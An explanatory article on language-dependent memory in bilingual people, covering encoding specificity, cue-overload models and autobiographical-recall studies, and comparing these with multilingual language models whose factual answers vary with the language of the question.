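# Language-dependent memory in bilingual people and what it implies for multilingual language models

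## Why the language of a question can change the answer

Language-dependent memory is the tendency of bilingual people to recall something more easily in the language in which they learned it. It affects memories of life events, facts learned in school and general knowledge. Multilingual language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to behave similarly. The same model can give different answers to a question depending on whether it is asked in English, Arabic or Hindi.

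If an interviewer asks a woman who grew up in China and now lives in Chicago to name four lakes, she might begin with Lake Michigan and Lake Ontario in English but with Qinghai Lake and Lake Poyang in Mandarin. In *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that used this task with Mandarin–English bilinguals. The language of the question changed their answers more on open questions like this one than on questions with a single correct answer.

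In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked language models which country the artist Rashed Al Shashai comes from. Several models correctly answered Saudi Arabia in Arabic but failed in English, Hindi and Swahili. Models have improved a good deal since then, but in *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) still found questions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got right in only one of two languages.

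In both cases, the content of the question stays the same, but the answer changes with the language. Such an answer, whether from a person or a model, is called a language-dependent answer. The term describes only the question and the answer, and quite different processes can produce the same pattern. In another example, from Aggarwal and colleagues, Meta's model Llama-3-70B placed Dijon in France when asked in English. When asked in Hindi, it placed Dijon in Brazil and went on to describe Rio de Janeiro, so it had evidently mistaken the Hindi spelling of Dijon for part of the name Rio de Janeiro. The woman in Chicago, by contrast, understood the question both times.

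The two cases also differ in how many correct answers they have. "Name four lakes" has several, so both of her lists are right. The question about Al Shashai has only one, so a model that gets it right only in Arabic is wrong in every other language. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) gives an example closer to the lakes, the nationality of a public figure with two citizenships. A model may favour one country in English and the other in Bulgarian without being wrong in either.

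### Words for memory and for bilingual speakers

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (forming a memory), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (recalling it later). When a person answers "I don't know", she may never have learned the fact, may have lost it, or may still have it but be unable to recall it. Asking in another language sometimes shows which. The encyclopedia entry describes one of its authors, who grew up in Moldova speaking Romanian and moved to the United States at 17. This author recalls a childhood phone number easily in Romanian but struggles to recall it in English. Because the number is still stored, the difficulty in English must lie in retrieval.

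Long-term memory that people can put into words has two main parts. Episodic memory is memory of events and their circumstances, such as a particular afternoon at a grandmother's house. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that bees pollinate flowers or that Hawaii is an island in the Pacific. Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of her own life. It consists largely of episodes but also includes facts about oneself, and an old phone number is probably one of those.

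Research on bilinguals has paid more attention to semantic memory than to episodic memory. In *Bilingual Episodic Memory*, Schrauf, Pavlenko and Dewaele (2003) observed that the theories of bilingual memory current at the time were essentially theories of semantic memory, which explained how bilinguals get from the words of each language to what the words stand for. Semantic memory is more useful for a comparison with language models, because a model has no childhood experiences to recall.

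A bilingual person's first language is the one she learned first, usually at home, and her second is the one she learned later. Her proficiency in each is how well she speaks, understands and reads it. The order of learning does not determine proficiency, since someone who emigrates young may become stronger in her second language. The age at which she learned each language matters separately, because it determines which period of her life, and so which memories, went with which language. Bilinguals who are about equally proficient in both languages are called balanced, and those who are clearly stronger in one are called unbalanced. Balance is a matter of degree, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues warn against treating bilingualism as a single category.

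If a bilingual person does badly in her weaker language, she may have failed to retrieve the fact, but she may also have only partly understood the question or lacked the words to answer. Testing balanced bilinguals, who are about equally proficient in both languages, largely avoids this problem. They also show language-dependent memory most clearly in studies of learning. Much the same problem arises with language models, which are far worse at Yorùbá than at English.

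### How a multilingual model comes to state a fact

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers set by training. During training, the program predicts the next token of an existing text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. It then repeats this with the next passage. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, put quiz questions in six European languages to 30 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights each. The training text for one of the smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, contained six trillion tokens.

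Modern training collections contain text in more than 1,000 languages, as Romanou and colleagues note, but little text is available in most of them. In *NaijaFacts*, a set of questions about official Nigerian statistics, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) found that the Nigerian languages had between ten and a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles than well-documented languages with as many speakers.

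All of the training text adjusts the same set of weights. Developers do not normally reserve weights for Arabic, and the model keeps no record linking a fact to the date, place and language of the passage it came from. A newspaper article about Al Shashai shifts many of these weights slightly, and the next passage, perhaps a French recipe, shifts many of the same ones again. Some specialisation by language can still develop during training. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) looks for it by measuring how far the activity of single units inside a model concentrates on one language.

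So a model has nothing like the bilingual's recollection of having learned her phone number in Romanian. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct part of the history from the training text, but most companies do not publish theirs. Mosolova and Seddah searched OLMo's training text for the key words of their quiz topics and found that about a fifth of the topics occurred fewer than 100,000 times. Training corresponds only loosely to "encoding", and answering to "retrieval", because a model has no single moment of learning that a later question could bring back.

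The language of a question reaches the model only through the tokens of the prompt, which is the text that the user supplies. A question in Arabic and its English translation share hardly any tokens, so the two computations start from different numbers. They then run through the same weights, one layer after another (Google's Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers). Many researchers think that the two computations converge along the way. According to the account that von Rad and colleagues draw from earlier work, the model turns the prompt into an internal representation that the languages share, finds the answer in its middle layers, and converts it into words in the language of the answer in its last layers.

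If that is right, errors can arise in the early layers, as they did with Dijon in Hindi, or in the last layers, which can produce the wrong word even after the middle layers have reached the right answer. A model also builds its answer one token at a time, so it can get the first token right and a later one wrong. For this reason, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), a study of the older models LLaMA2 and BLOOM, counts only complete answers as correct.

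Afolabi and colleagues tested whether models fail because they can't express the answer in the language of the question. They asked eight models questions about Nigeria in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and requested the answers in English. If the models had the facts and merely could not express them in Yorùbá, this should have helped, but average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every language. The researchers conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá lacks the fact. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the model may have the fact but fail to understand the question in Yorùbá. On average, the same models did better on the same facts when the question was in English. The result is still evidence against the idea that most failures happen when the model expresses its answer.

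Answers also vary by chance. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software around it usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities. The same question in the same language can therefore get different answers, so a single pair of replies in English and German is weak evidence that the language made a difference. Manev drew ten answers to each question at each of two levels of randomness before comparing languages.

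### What it would mean for knowledge to be unified

As a working definition, a subject has unified knowledge if it can draw on one body of information whatever language a question is in. Aggarwal and colleagues ask whether models instead hold "isolated linguistic silos", in which case a model could use what it learned from Arabic text only to answer questions in Arabic.

Many wrong or varying answers have no bearing on whether a model is unified. *NaijaFacts* includes questions such as what Nigeria's total fertility rate was in 2023. A model may give the right figure in English but the wrong one in Yorùbá, which Afolabi and colleagues call a language effect, or it may be wrong in every language because it never learned the figure, which they call a knowledge effect. Only the language effect bears on unity, because a model can lack a fact altogether and still be unified.

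Some questions have different right answers in different languages. *Location Not Found* (2026) instructs its question writers to produce such questions and mentions the grammatical gender of the word "sun", which is feminine in German, masculine in French, and has no answer in English. Romanou and colleagues separate out questions about speed limits or voting ages, where the answer depends on the country. For those, the language of the question is at best a hint about which country is meant, since Spanish is the language of some twenty countries, each with its own highway code. A model that changes its answer on these questions may be responding as a well-informed person would.

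A "yes" to a yes-or-no question can confirm either the wording of the question or the actual state of affairs, and languages differ in which they prefer. Asked "Isn't Dijon in Brazil?", an English speaker who knows where Dijon is answers "no", while a Japanese speaker with the same knowledge may well answer "yes", meaning that it isn't. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) points out that a language model can also change its "yes" to a "no" without changing its judgment. A researcher who counts every "yes" as agreement will then record a disagreement between languages that doesn't exist.

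A model can also get a question right in only one language by luck. The questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* have four options, so a model that knows nothing and guesses independently in two languages will be right in exactly one of them 37.5 per cent of the time (2 × 1/4 × 3/4). One such result is therefore not enough to conclude that the model had the knowledge in one language and lost it in the other. Guessing is less of a problem in *NaijaFacts*, because models must write out the answer.

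Even after excluding all of these, there are still questions that have the same correct answer everywhere but that a model reliably gets right in one language and wrong in another. The question about Al Shashai seems to be one of them. Whether such a case counts against unified knowledge depends on how strictly we read the word "can" in the definition. The author from Moldova cannot readily give the phone number in English, but could presumably recite it in Romanian and translate it digit by digit, and hardly anyone would say the author doesn't know it.

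Models can sometimes reach another language's answers indirectly too. Manev instructed Gemma 3 12B, in English, to answer from the point of view of someone from a German-, Spanish- or Bulgarian-speaking population. In eight of nine comparisons, its English answers moved towards those it gave in the other language, most clearly for German and Bulgarian. Manev infers that the inconsistency arises at least partly because the model could give either answer and the language influences which one it gives. That seems plausible for questions about people with two nationalities. It is less clear for questions with one correct answer, where an instruction to answer like a Bulgarian might just make Bulgarian-sounding guesses more likely, whether or not the model has stored the fact.

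If a language model's answer to a question depends on the language it is asked in, is that a reason to doubt that its knowledge is unified? Bilingual people's recall also depends on language, yet nearly everyone treats each of them as a single knower. Does their case help answer the question about models?

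## Encoding specificity: how a matching context helps recall

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues give five possible explanations of language-dependent memory and consider the encoding specificity principle the most established. The principle came from experiments that used lists of English words and did not study bilingualism.

Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson stated the encoding specificity principle in 1973, in two parts. The first, as quoted in *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012), is that "specific encoding operations performed on what is perceived determine what is stored". An encoding operation is whatever a person does with what she perceives, such as reading the word "water" on a list and thinking of a drink. The second part is that what is stored determines which retrieval cues can later bring the memory back. A retrieval cue is anything present at the time of recall that may help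 a person remember, such as a question, a smell or another word. If she thought of a drink when she read "water", a mention of whisky should later help her remember that the word was on the list. A mention of lakes should help much less, even though lakes are also related to water.

The principle was about episodic memory, which is memory for particular occasions. Someone who forgets that "water" was on the list still knows the word and what it means, but doesn't remember encountering it there.

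### Memories that are stored but out of reach

The principle only makes sense if people store more than they can recall at any one moment. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) tested this with 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each student heard one recorded list of words sorted into categories such as four-footed animals (cow, rat), weapons (bomb, cannon) and crimes (treason, theft). The experimenters told them to remember the words and ignore the category names. The nine kinds of list had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four per category. Half of each class then wrote the words they remembered on blank numbered lines, while the other half used answer sheets with the category names printed on them.

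The category names helped most on the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students who had the names recalled 19.8 more words on average (126 per cent more) than students who did not, or about 35 words against fewer than 16. On the list of 12 words from three categories, the names made no reliable difference, presumably because most students could remember three categories without help.

Both halves of a class had heard the same list under the same conditions, so they must have had much the same words in memory when the test began. Tulving and Pearlstone call a memory available if it is still in storage, and accessible if the present cue brings it back. Many of the words that the students with blank lines left out were therefore available but not accessible.

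A student who sees "four-footed animals" could guess "cow" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from surveys of the words that people usually name for each category. On one list where the category names had helped only a little, students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words each than the others. Guessing alone should have added about 0.16 correct words per student, but these students got 1.7 more words right, about ten times as many.

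The category names helped students remember more of the categories. On lists with two or four words per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all, with or without the names. Once a student had recalled one weapon, seeing the word "weapons" didn't help her recall others. The students with blank lines then took a second test with the category names. They recalled more words than before on every list except the one with 12 words in three categories, but still slightly fewer than the students who had seen the names from the start.

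What a person can recall also changes even when the cues stay the same. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving had people study one list and then tested their recall three times in succession. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests. Failing to recall a word once is therefore weak evidence that a person has lost it from memory, or even that she couldn't recall it a few minutes later.

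### When a weak cue works better than a strong one

Almost any theory of memory predicts that a category name will help people recall its members, so to test encoding specificity, Thomson and Tulving needed cues for which theories made different predictions. Other psychologists held the associative continuity hypothesis, which predicts that if people strongly associate "white" with "black", then "white" will help them recall "black" from a list, whatever they were thinking when they studied it.

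Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, chose words that each had a strong cue and a weak cue, such as "white" and "train" for BLACK. In earlier surveys, where people gave the first word that came to mind, strong cues had produced the intended word 42 per cent of the time on average and weak cues 1 per cent. In the first experiment, 180 students studied 24 words, either alone or next to a weak or strong cue. Students who had studied the words with weak cues recalled an average of 15.7 words when they saw the same cues again, 13.9 when they saw the strong cues instead, and 10.7 with no cues. Students who had studied the words alone recalled 19.0 with the strong cues. These results are hard to explain if a cue works only when a person has encoded the word in relation to it, because the strong cues should then not have helped students who had studied weak ones. They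 are also hard to explain if old associations are enough, because the strong cues should then have helped those students as much as they helped students who had studied the words alone.

Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues while studying, so in the second experiment they gave students a reason to pay attention to them. Students first went through two lists on which the weak cues came back at the test. These students recalled an average of 18.3 words out of 24. Then, without warning, some of them got the strong cues instead. They recalled about 5.5 words, no better than students who unexpectedly got no cues, who recalled 7.1. The strong cues did help students who had been studying the words without cues. Those students recalled 16 or 17 words with the strong cues and 11 without them.

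The sudden switch may just have confused people, or they may have got into the habit of answering every cue with something only loosely related. Thomson and Tulving raised both possibilities and ran a third experiment to address them, mixing weak and strong pairs in every list. They present all three experiments as support for encoding specificity.

### Words that people could recall but not recognise

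Recognising a word is usually easier than recalling it, because the word is already on the page. One influential theory of the time, generation-recognition, accounted for this by treating recognition as a step in recall. Given the cue "white", a person thinks of several related words, including "black", and then checks which of them she remembers from the list. If recall works this way, she shouldn't be able to recall a word she can't recognise.

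Tulving, in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had already found some exceptions. Sixteen people learned 48 word pairs until they got through the whole list twice without a mistake. Tulving then showed them the second word of each pair, and they failed to recognise about 10 per cent of the words they had just recalled perfectly.

In 1973 Tulving and Thomson produced a much larger effect, in an experiment with four stages:

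1. Participants studied weakly related pairs such as whisky–WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals, and they knew that the other word might help them later.
2. They saw a new cue that was strongly related to the studied word but suggested another side of its meaning, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. Often one of the six was "water".
3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they remembered from the study list.
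4. They saw the original cues, such as "whisky", and tried to recall the word that had gone with each.

Participants circled only 24 per cent of the studied words they had written down themselves, but recalled 63 per cent when given the original cues. So a participant could write "water", fail to recognise it as a studied word, and then recall it when given the cue "whisky".

Ozubko (2021) uses the word GENERAL to show how encoding specificity accounts for this. Someone who studies it alongside "military" may picture an army officer. If she later sees it alongside "specific", the word has a different meaning and does little to remind her of the officer.

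Another explanation is that participants circled a word only when they felt certain. Such caution could account for some of the gap, but it ought to lower recognition of all words to a similar degree, and recognition varied greatly from word to word. *Encoding specificity revisited* reports that participants recognised CUT, BUG and QUEEN more than half of the time, but never recognised COLD, LIGHT or WATER, even though at least 13 people had written down each word. Participants also often recognised WEAK, which they had studied with "brave" and later produced in response to "strong". Both cues suggest much the same sense of the word.

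*Encoding specificity revisited* then tests whether a shift in meaning explains the difference. Sixty participants studied words such as WOMAN with a cue that was either similar in meaning ("milkmaid") or contrasting ("groom"). They later wrote the word down in response to a new cue, again either similar ("female") or contrasting ("man"). If the shift matters, they should have recognised the word best when both cues were of the same type. They recognised 46 per cent of the words when both cues were similar and 53 per cent when both were contrasting. Recognition was lower, as expected, when a contrasting cue was followed by a similar one (32 per cent), but not when a similar cue was followed by a contrasting one (46 per cent). A shift in meaning therefore explains at most part of the failure.

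### From paired words to surroundings

In all of these experiments, the cue was a word that people had deliberately studied together with the one they had to remember. People also take in things they aren't trying to learn, such as the room they are in, and the same reasoning suggests that these could serve as cues later. People remember more when their circumstances at retrieval resemble those at encoding, an effect psychologists call context-dependent memory.

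In the best-known example, from 1975, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley had scuba divers learn lists of words on land or underwater, then recall them in the same place or the other one. The divers remembered words better in the place where they had learned them. This was true even of words learned underwater, so the explanation can't just be that it's hard to think underwater.

Attempts to replicate the result have been mixed. Jaap Murre later repeated the diver experiment with a somewhat different procedure and did not find the advantage. In a 2001 meta-analysis of studies on surroundings and memory, Steven Smith and Edward Vela found a reliable but modest effect overall. The effect was smaller when people had other cues to rely on, either during learning or at the test, and when they pictured the original surroundings.

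Marian (1999), in *Language-Dependent Memory*, contrasts the drastic change of going underwater with experiments where people merely moved from one room to another. Researchers have also looked for similar effects of a person's internal state. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues cite a study in which people who had learned something while drunk remembered it better when they were drunk again. Marian notes that many studies have supported such an effect for mood and many others have challenged it. She proposed that the language people are speaking can also act as such a context.

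If the case for context-dependent memory rested entirely on the diver experiment, Murre's result would be a serious problem. The meta-analysis is stronger evidence that the effect exists, but it also implies that a change of surroundings should make little difference when the question itself is already a good cue.

### How well a cue singles out one memory

*The myth of the encoding-retrieval match* (Nairne, 2002) argues that a cue aids recall by helping a person tell one memory apart from others. A closer match between the cue and the original experience usually makes this easier, so it usually goes with better recall, but Nairne considered that relationship "correlational rather than causal". Extra matching information doesn't help if it fits the competing memories just as well.

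Psychologists already knew that a cue loses power as more memories become attached to it, which they call cue overload. Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, mention an experiment by Fergus Craik and Tulving in which one cue went with one, four or eight words. The more words shared the cue, the less often people recalled any given one. But many researchers treated overload as a complication that sometimes gets in the way of the match. On Nairne's view, the two always work together, and a simple formula shows how:

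P(E₁ | X) = s(X, E₁) / [s(X, E₁) + s(X, E₂) + … + s(X, Eₙ)]

Here X is the cue, which includes everything present at retrieval that could help. E₁ is the memory the person is looking for, and E₂ to Eₙ are the other memories the cue might bring up. The term s(X, E₁) is the strength of E₁ under the cue, meaning how closely the two match, and the other s terms are the strengths of the other memories. P(E₁ | X) is the probability that the person recalls E₁ given X. Under the ratio rule, this probability is the strength of E₁ divided by the summed strengths of E₁ to Eₙ.

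Suppose a woman is trying to remember the name of a café in Lisbon where she once had a good cake. The question "Where was that good cake?" brings to mind the right café and three others, each with a strength of 2, so her chance of recalling the right one is 2/8, or 25 per cent. Now suppose she is back in Lisbon, and being there adds 4 to the strength of the right memory. How much this helps depends entirely on the other cafés.

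| The other candidates | Chance elsewhere | Chance in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Three cafés in other cities | 2/8 = 25% | 6/12 = 50% |
| One café in Lisbon, two in other cities | 2/8 = 25% | 6/16 = 37.5% |
| Three cafés in Lisbon, each also gaining 4 | 2/8 = 25% | 6/24 = 25% |
| Three cafés in Lisbon that she associates more closely with the city, each gaining 8 | 2/8 = 25% | 6/36 = 17% |
| Weak rivals from other cities, because the question is very specific | 38/40 = 95% | 42/44 = 95.5% |

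The match between Lisbon and the right memory improves by the same amount in every row. That improvement doubles her chance of recalling the right memory when the rival memories come from elsewhere, makes no difference when they all come from Lisbon, and lowers her chance in the fourth row. In the last row, someone asks her for the café where she left her passport. That question already points to a single memory, so the city adds almost nothing. This may be why Smith and Vela found that surroundings had smaller effects when people had other cues, and it will matter again for questions that have only one correct answer.

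The numbers are invented, and adding a fixed amount for the context is a simplification. The formula also implies that the woman always recalls some café, because the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 100 per cent. In real life, she might well recall none. To allow for that, one would have to set a minimum strength that a memory must reach, or treat "nothing comes to mind" as another candidate.

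Lu and Goh (2009) tested Nairne's argument in *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match*. Forty students studied sets of ten unrelated word pairs, such as ABORT–DONKEY, and then tried to recall one of the second words. They saw either "abort" alone or "abort" with the description "a four-footed animal", which should improve the match. When DONKEY was the only animal in the set, adding the description raised recall from 24 to 37 per cent. When all ten second words were animals, recall was 28 per cent with or without the description. Lu and Goh had picked animals that few people name when asked for one, to make lucky guesses less likely.

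Extra information did no harm in that experiment, though Nairne had argued that it could. Poirier and colleagues did find harm when they measured speed. Participants first learned a few targets, each with two or three cues, until they made few mistakes. Some cues belonged to one target and others to two. Under some conditions, people responded more slowly when they saw more of the cues they had learned, because the added cues also pointed to another target. They generally still found the right target, so the result is stronger evidence that a shared cue can slow people down than that it makes them forget.

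None of this refutes Tulving and Thomson's claim. As Poirier and colleagues point out, encoding specificity means that a cue must have some connection with what the person stored in order to work at all. Later readers of the principle added the claim that more overlap always means better recall, which Nairne's argument undermines. Matching still helps when competition from other words stays the same. In a second experiment, Lu and Goh compared cues that students had studied with the word against strongly related cues that were new to them. When other words on the list also fitted the cue, students recalled 24 per cent of the words with the studied cues and 16 per cent with the new ones. When no other words fitted, the figures were 41 and 35 per cent.

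If a language acts as a context, a great many memories share it. Someone who spoke only Romanian until the age of 17 formed all her childhood memories in that language, so hearing it can do little to help her recall one rather than another. But it could strongly favour her childhood memories as a group over those from after she moved to the United States.

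## Recalling life events in two languages

If using a language makes all the memories associated with it easier to recall, a bilingual immigrant should recall more of her early life when interviewed in her first language and more of her later life when interviewed in her second. Marian tested this in two experiments with Cornell University students who had grown up speaking Russian and then moved to the United States.

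### Sixteen words, sixteen stories

The 20 students in the first experiment had immigrated at an average age of 14 and were now about 22. All spoke Russian and English fluently, though twelve preferred English and four preferred Russian. They thought the study was about storytelling in Slavic and Germanic languages. Each student gave one interview entirely in Russian and one entirely in English, and half started with Russian. In each interview, the student heard eight words, such as "summer", "doctor", "bride" or "getting lost", and told the first story from their own life that each word brought to mind. No student heard the same word in both languages.

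After the last story, the experimenter asked which language the student had spoken or heard during each event. Marian counted an event as a Russian memory if the language was Russian, even if the event took place in the United States, and as mixed if both languages were in use. The averages per student were as follows.

| | Russian interview | English interview |
|---|---|---|
| Russian memories | 5.15 | 2.85 |
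| English memories | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| Mixed memories | 1.45 | 1.75 |

Chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the first two rows in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The small difference in mixed memories could easily be due to chance. The students also recalled earlier events in Russian, from an average age of 13.1, compared with 16.1 in English.

These results don't show whether the language of the whole conversation made the difference or just the language of the cue word. A Russian cue word might bring back occasions when someone had used that word. In the second experiment, 24 other students again gave one interview in each language, but the experimenter said half of the cue words in the other language. For example, a student in the Russian interview might hear the English word "snow" and then have to describe the memory in Russian. Each row below covers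 96 memories.

| Interview | Cue word | Russian | English | Mixed | Russian memories per English memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Russian | 75 | 10 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Russian | English | 66 | 17 | 13 | 3.9 |
| English | Russian | 59 | 27 | 10 | 2.2 |
| English | English | 48 | 37 | 11 | 1.3 |

The language of the interview and the language of the cue words both affected recall, and their effects were additive. Switching the interview from English to Russian produced 16 more Russian memories when the cue words were Russian and 18 more when they were English. Switching only the cue words to Russian produced 11 more in the English interview and 9 more in the Russian one. The interview language had the larger effect, though the difference was statistically reliable only for English memories. Marian and Neisser later published the two experiments in a journal article, *Language-dependent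 recall of autobiographical memories* (2000), and drew the same conclusions.

### How much a matching language helps

The ratio rule gives a rough measure of the effect, although Marian did not use it herself. Let R be the combined strength of a student's Russian memories under a typical cue word, E the combined strength of the English ones, and m the number by which a matching language multiplies a memory's strength. Under the ratio rule, the odds between two groups of memories depend only on the strengths of those two groups, so we can leave the mixed memories out. The first experiment then gives two equations:

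Russian interview: (m × R) / E = 5.15 / 1.30 = 3.96

English interview: R / (m × E) = 2.85 / 3.35 = 0.85

Dividing the first by the second gives m² = 4.66, so m is about 2.2. Multiplying them gives (R/E)² = 3.37, so R is about 1.8 times E. A matching language therefore roughly doubles the strength of a memory. The Russian memories were nearly twice as strong as the English ones to begin with, perhaps because the students had spent about twice as many years in Russian as in English.

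Two equations with two unknowns will fit almost any result, so this calculation estimates the effect but doesn't test the rule. It also assumes that a match helps equally in both languages. The second experiment provides a modest check, since comparing its all-Russian and all-English conditions in the same way gives a factor of 2.4, close to the first estimate. The smallest group had only ten memories, so neither estimate is precise.

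A factor of about two matters a lot for a cue like "summer", which fits hundreds of memories. If the Russian and English memories it brings up start out equally strong, the chance of recalling a Russian one is 69 per cent in Russian and 31 per cent in English. The language should matter much less if someone asks about one particular summer in Russia, just as being back in Lisbon added almost nothing to the question about the passport.

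Students in these experiments reported only the first memory that each cue brought to mind, so the results don't show what else they could have recalled. A student who heard "summer" in English and talked about a job in Ithaca may also have been able to recall a Russian-speaking summer. Students recalled a memory for 318 of 320 cues in the first experiment and for all 384 in the second. Even when everything was in English, students in the second experiment recalled more memories from Russian-speaking times than from English-speaking ones.

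To show that some memories are accessible in only one language, an experimenter would have to ask about the same events in both. Marian mentions a child who learned a French song on holiday, couldn't remember it back in the United States, and sang it easily once he was among French speakers again. This sounds like a real failure of recall, but a song consists of words in one language, and the child's surroundings had changed along with the language.

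### Immigrants who had used both languages for decades

Earlier studies had mostly looked at how old people were at the time of the events they recalled. According to Marian, Bugelski found in 1977 that when Spanish–English bilinguals responded to English words, 70 per cent of their thoughts came from adult life and 13 per cent from childhood. For the same words in Spanish, the figures were 43 and 45 per cent. However, Sorokina (2019) points out in *When Do Memories Go Away?* that Bugelski asked for people's first "thoughts", which may include associations that are not memories of events. Otoya, in a 1987 dissertation, asked for memories and also found that English words prompted ones from later in life, but only three of the six words she used in both languages showed a reliable difference.

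In *Bilingual Autobiographical Memory in Older Adult Immigrants*, Schrauf and Rubin (1998) expected the same pattern, but Spanish words did not bring back earlier events than English words did. Their twelve participants had left Spanish-speaking countries as adults and had lived in an English-speaking culture for at least 30 years. Each responded to 50 cue words in Spanish on one day and 50 in English on another, producing a much larger set of memories than either of Marian's. Marian cites a 1997 presentation by the same two researchers, in which the average age at the time of the event was 39.8 for Spanish cues and 40.6 for English ones.

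She argues that age is a poor measure for people like these, who had immigrated to the United States at about 28, were now about 65, and had used both languages in between. A memory from the age of 45 could be a Spanish memory or an English one, so a preference for Spanish memories need not show up as a preference for early ones. The contrast with Bugelski's participants makes her argument more plausible, because they reported that they hadn't used Spanish for ten years, so for them it belonged much more clearly to the past.

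Schrauf and Rubin had also asked participants to point out any memory that seemed to come to them in the other language. About a fifth of the memories did, and these followed the expected pattern, with Spanish for events before immigration and English for more recent ones. For *Internal languages of retrieval* (2000), Schrauf and Rubin invited eight of the twelve participants back. After each memory, participants noted whether it had come to them in Spanish, English, both or no language. The researchers explained this by comparing it to dreaming, since bilingual people often say they had a dream in one language or the other.

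| Cue word | Inner language | Share of that day's memories | Average age at the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 59% | 28.6 |
| Spanish | English | 21% | 52.9 |
| English | English | 36% | 48.2 |
| English | Spanish | 30% | 26.9 |

The remaining memories came in both languages or in none. Memories that came in Spanish were usually of events about two decades earlier than those that came in English, whichever language the researcher was speaking. Across all memories, though, the average age at the event was 34.8 on the Spanish day and 36.7 on the English day, so the language of the session again made little difference to how far back people went. Marian studied which memories a given language brought up, whereas Schrauf and Rubin studied which language each memory came in. They also asked participants what language they usually spoke with the people in each memory, which is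 close to what Marian asked, but they don't report whether Spanish cues brought up more of the events that took place in Spanish.

People may infer the inner language of a memory instead of noticing it. Someone who has just remembered her mother's kitchen in Buenos Aires knows that nobody there spoke English, and may conclude that the memory came to her in Spanish. Schrauf and Rubin believe that people can tell, and cite the consistency of their answers. Participants rated how strongly words featured in each memory from 1 to 7, giving an average of about 1.5 to the memories they had said came in no language and 5 to the rest. But they made the two judgements one right after the other, so a person who had guessed at the first would probably have given a matching answer to the second.

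*Two Measures of Bilingualism in the Memories of Immigrants and Indigenous Minorities* extends the method to five groups in Israel, including Georgian and Russian immigrants and Arabic speakers who had not immigrated. It reports that as many as 48 per cent of memories came in a language other than that of the session, so the inner language people report is not simply the language of the conversation.

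Later studies with cue words have mostly agreed with Marian. Sorokina describes a 2006 study in which Matsumoto and Stanny gave 40 cue words to 18 Japanese–English bilinguals. The participants recalled more Japanese memories when the words were in Japanese and more English ones when they were in English. Mortensen and colleagues found a similar effect in Danish–English bilinguals living in Denmark, and it was larger for words that are hard to picture. This makes sense if people go straight from a word like "beach" to an image but rely on language for a more abstract word.

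In 2016 Esposito and Baker-Ward reported that less proficient Spanish–English bilinguals recalled earlier memories when cued in Spanish than in English, while more proficient ones recalled events from about the same period of life in both languages. This seems to conflict with the studies of learning, in which balanced bilinguals show language-dependent memory most clearly. But Esposito and Baker-Ward did not ask which language people had been speaking during each event. Sorokina considers this a major limitation, and Marian saw the same problem in the work of Schrauf and Rubin.

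### Other explanations for the difference

The students in Marian's study were young during nearly all the events they had experienced in Russian. Perhaps hearing Russian reminded them of childhood, and they would have recalled childhood events just as readily whatever language those events had been in. Marian's way of sorting memories only partly rules this out. The memories she classed as Russian include some from after immigration, but she doesn't report separately whether those were also more frequent in the Russian interview.

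Larsen, Schrauf and colleagues (2002), in *Inner speech and bilingual autobiographical memory*, separated the effect of age from that of changing language. They tested 20 Poles who had emigrated to Denmark between 1969 and 1971. Most had lost their state jobs after the 1968 student protests, and the majority were Jews whom the government had scapegoated. None had expected to leave, and none spoke Danish beforehand. Ten had emigrated at about 24 and ten at about 34, and all had lived in Denmark for some 30 years. Participants recalled memories in response to 50 words in each language and said whether each memory had come to them in Polish or Danish. The share that came in Polish fell in the third decade of life for the younger group and in the fourth for the older group, so the change followed the move to Denmark rather than happening at a fixed age.

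That counts against age as the explanation for the inner language, but it doesn't establish that Danish cues bring up Danish memories, because Larsen and colleagues did not report on this. It also can't separate the effect of the Danish language from that of Denmark, since, as the researchers acknowledge, their participants changed language, culture and surroundings all at once. They still thought their group suited the question better than Marian's students, who had lived in the United States for only about seven years.

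Immigration also affects which years people remember best. Older adults usually recall an unusually large number of events from between the ages of 10 and 30, a pattern called the reminiscence bump. In the 1998 study by Schrauf and Rubin, the bump shifted to the years around immigration. It shifted in the same way in their 2001 study, *Effects of Voluntary Immigration on the Distribution of Autobiographical Memory*, in which ten immigrants told their life stories once in each language. Marian's students, who had immigrated as teenagers, recalled unusually little from just after the move, and their memories became more frequent again after three or four years. These patterns cannot explain the difference between her two interviews, because the same students gave both.

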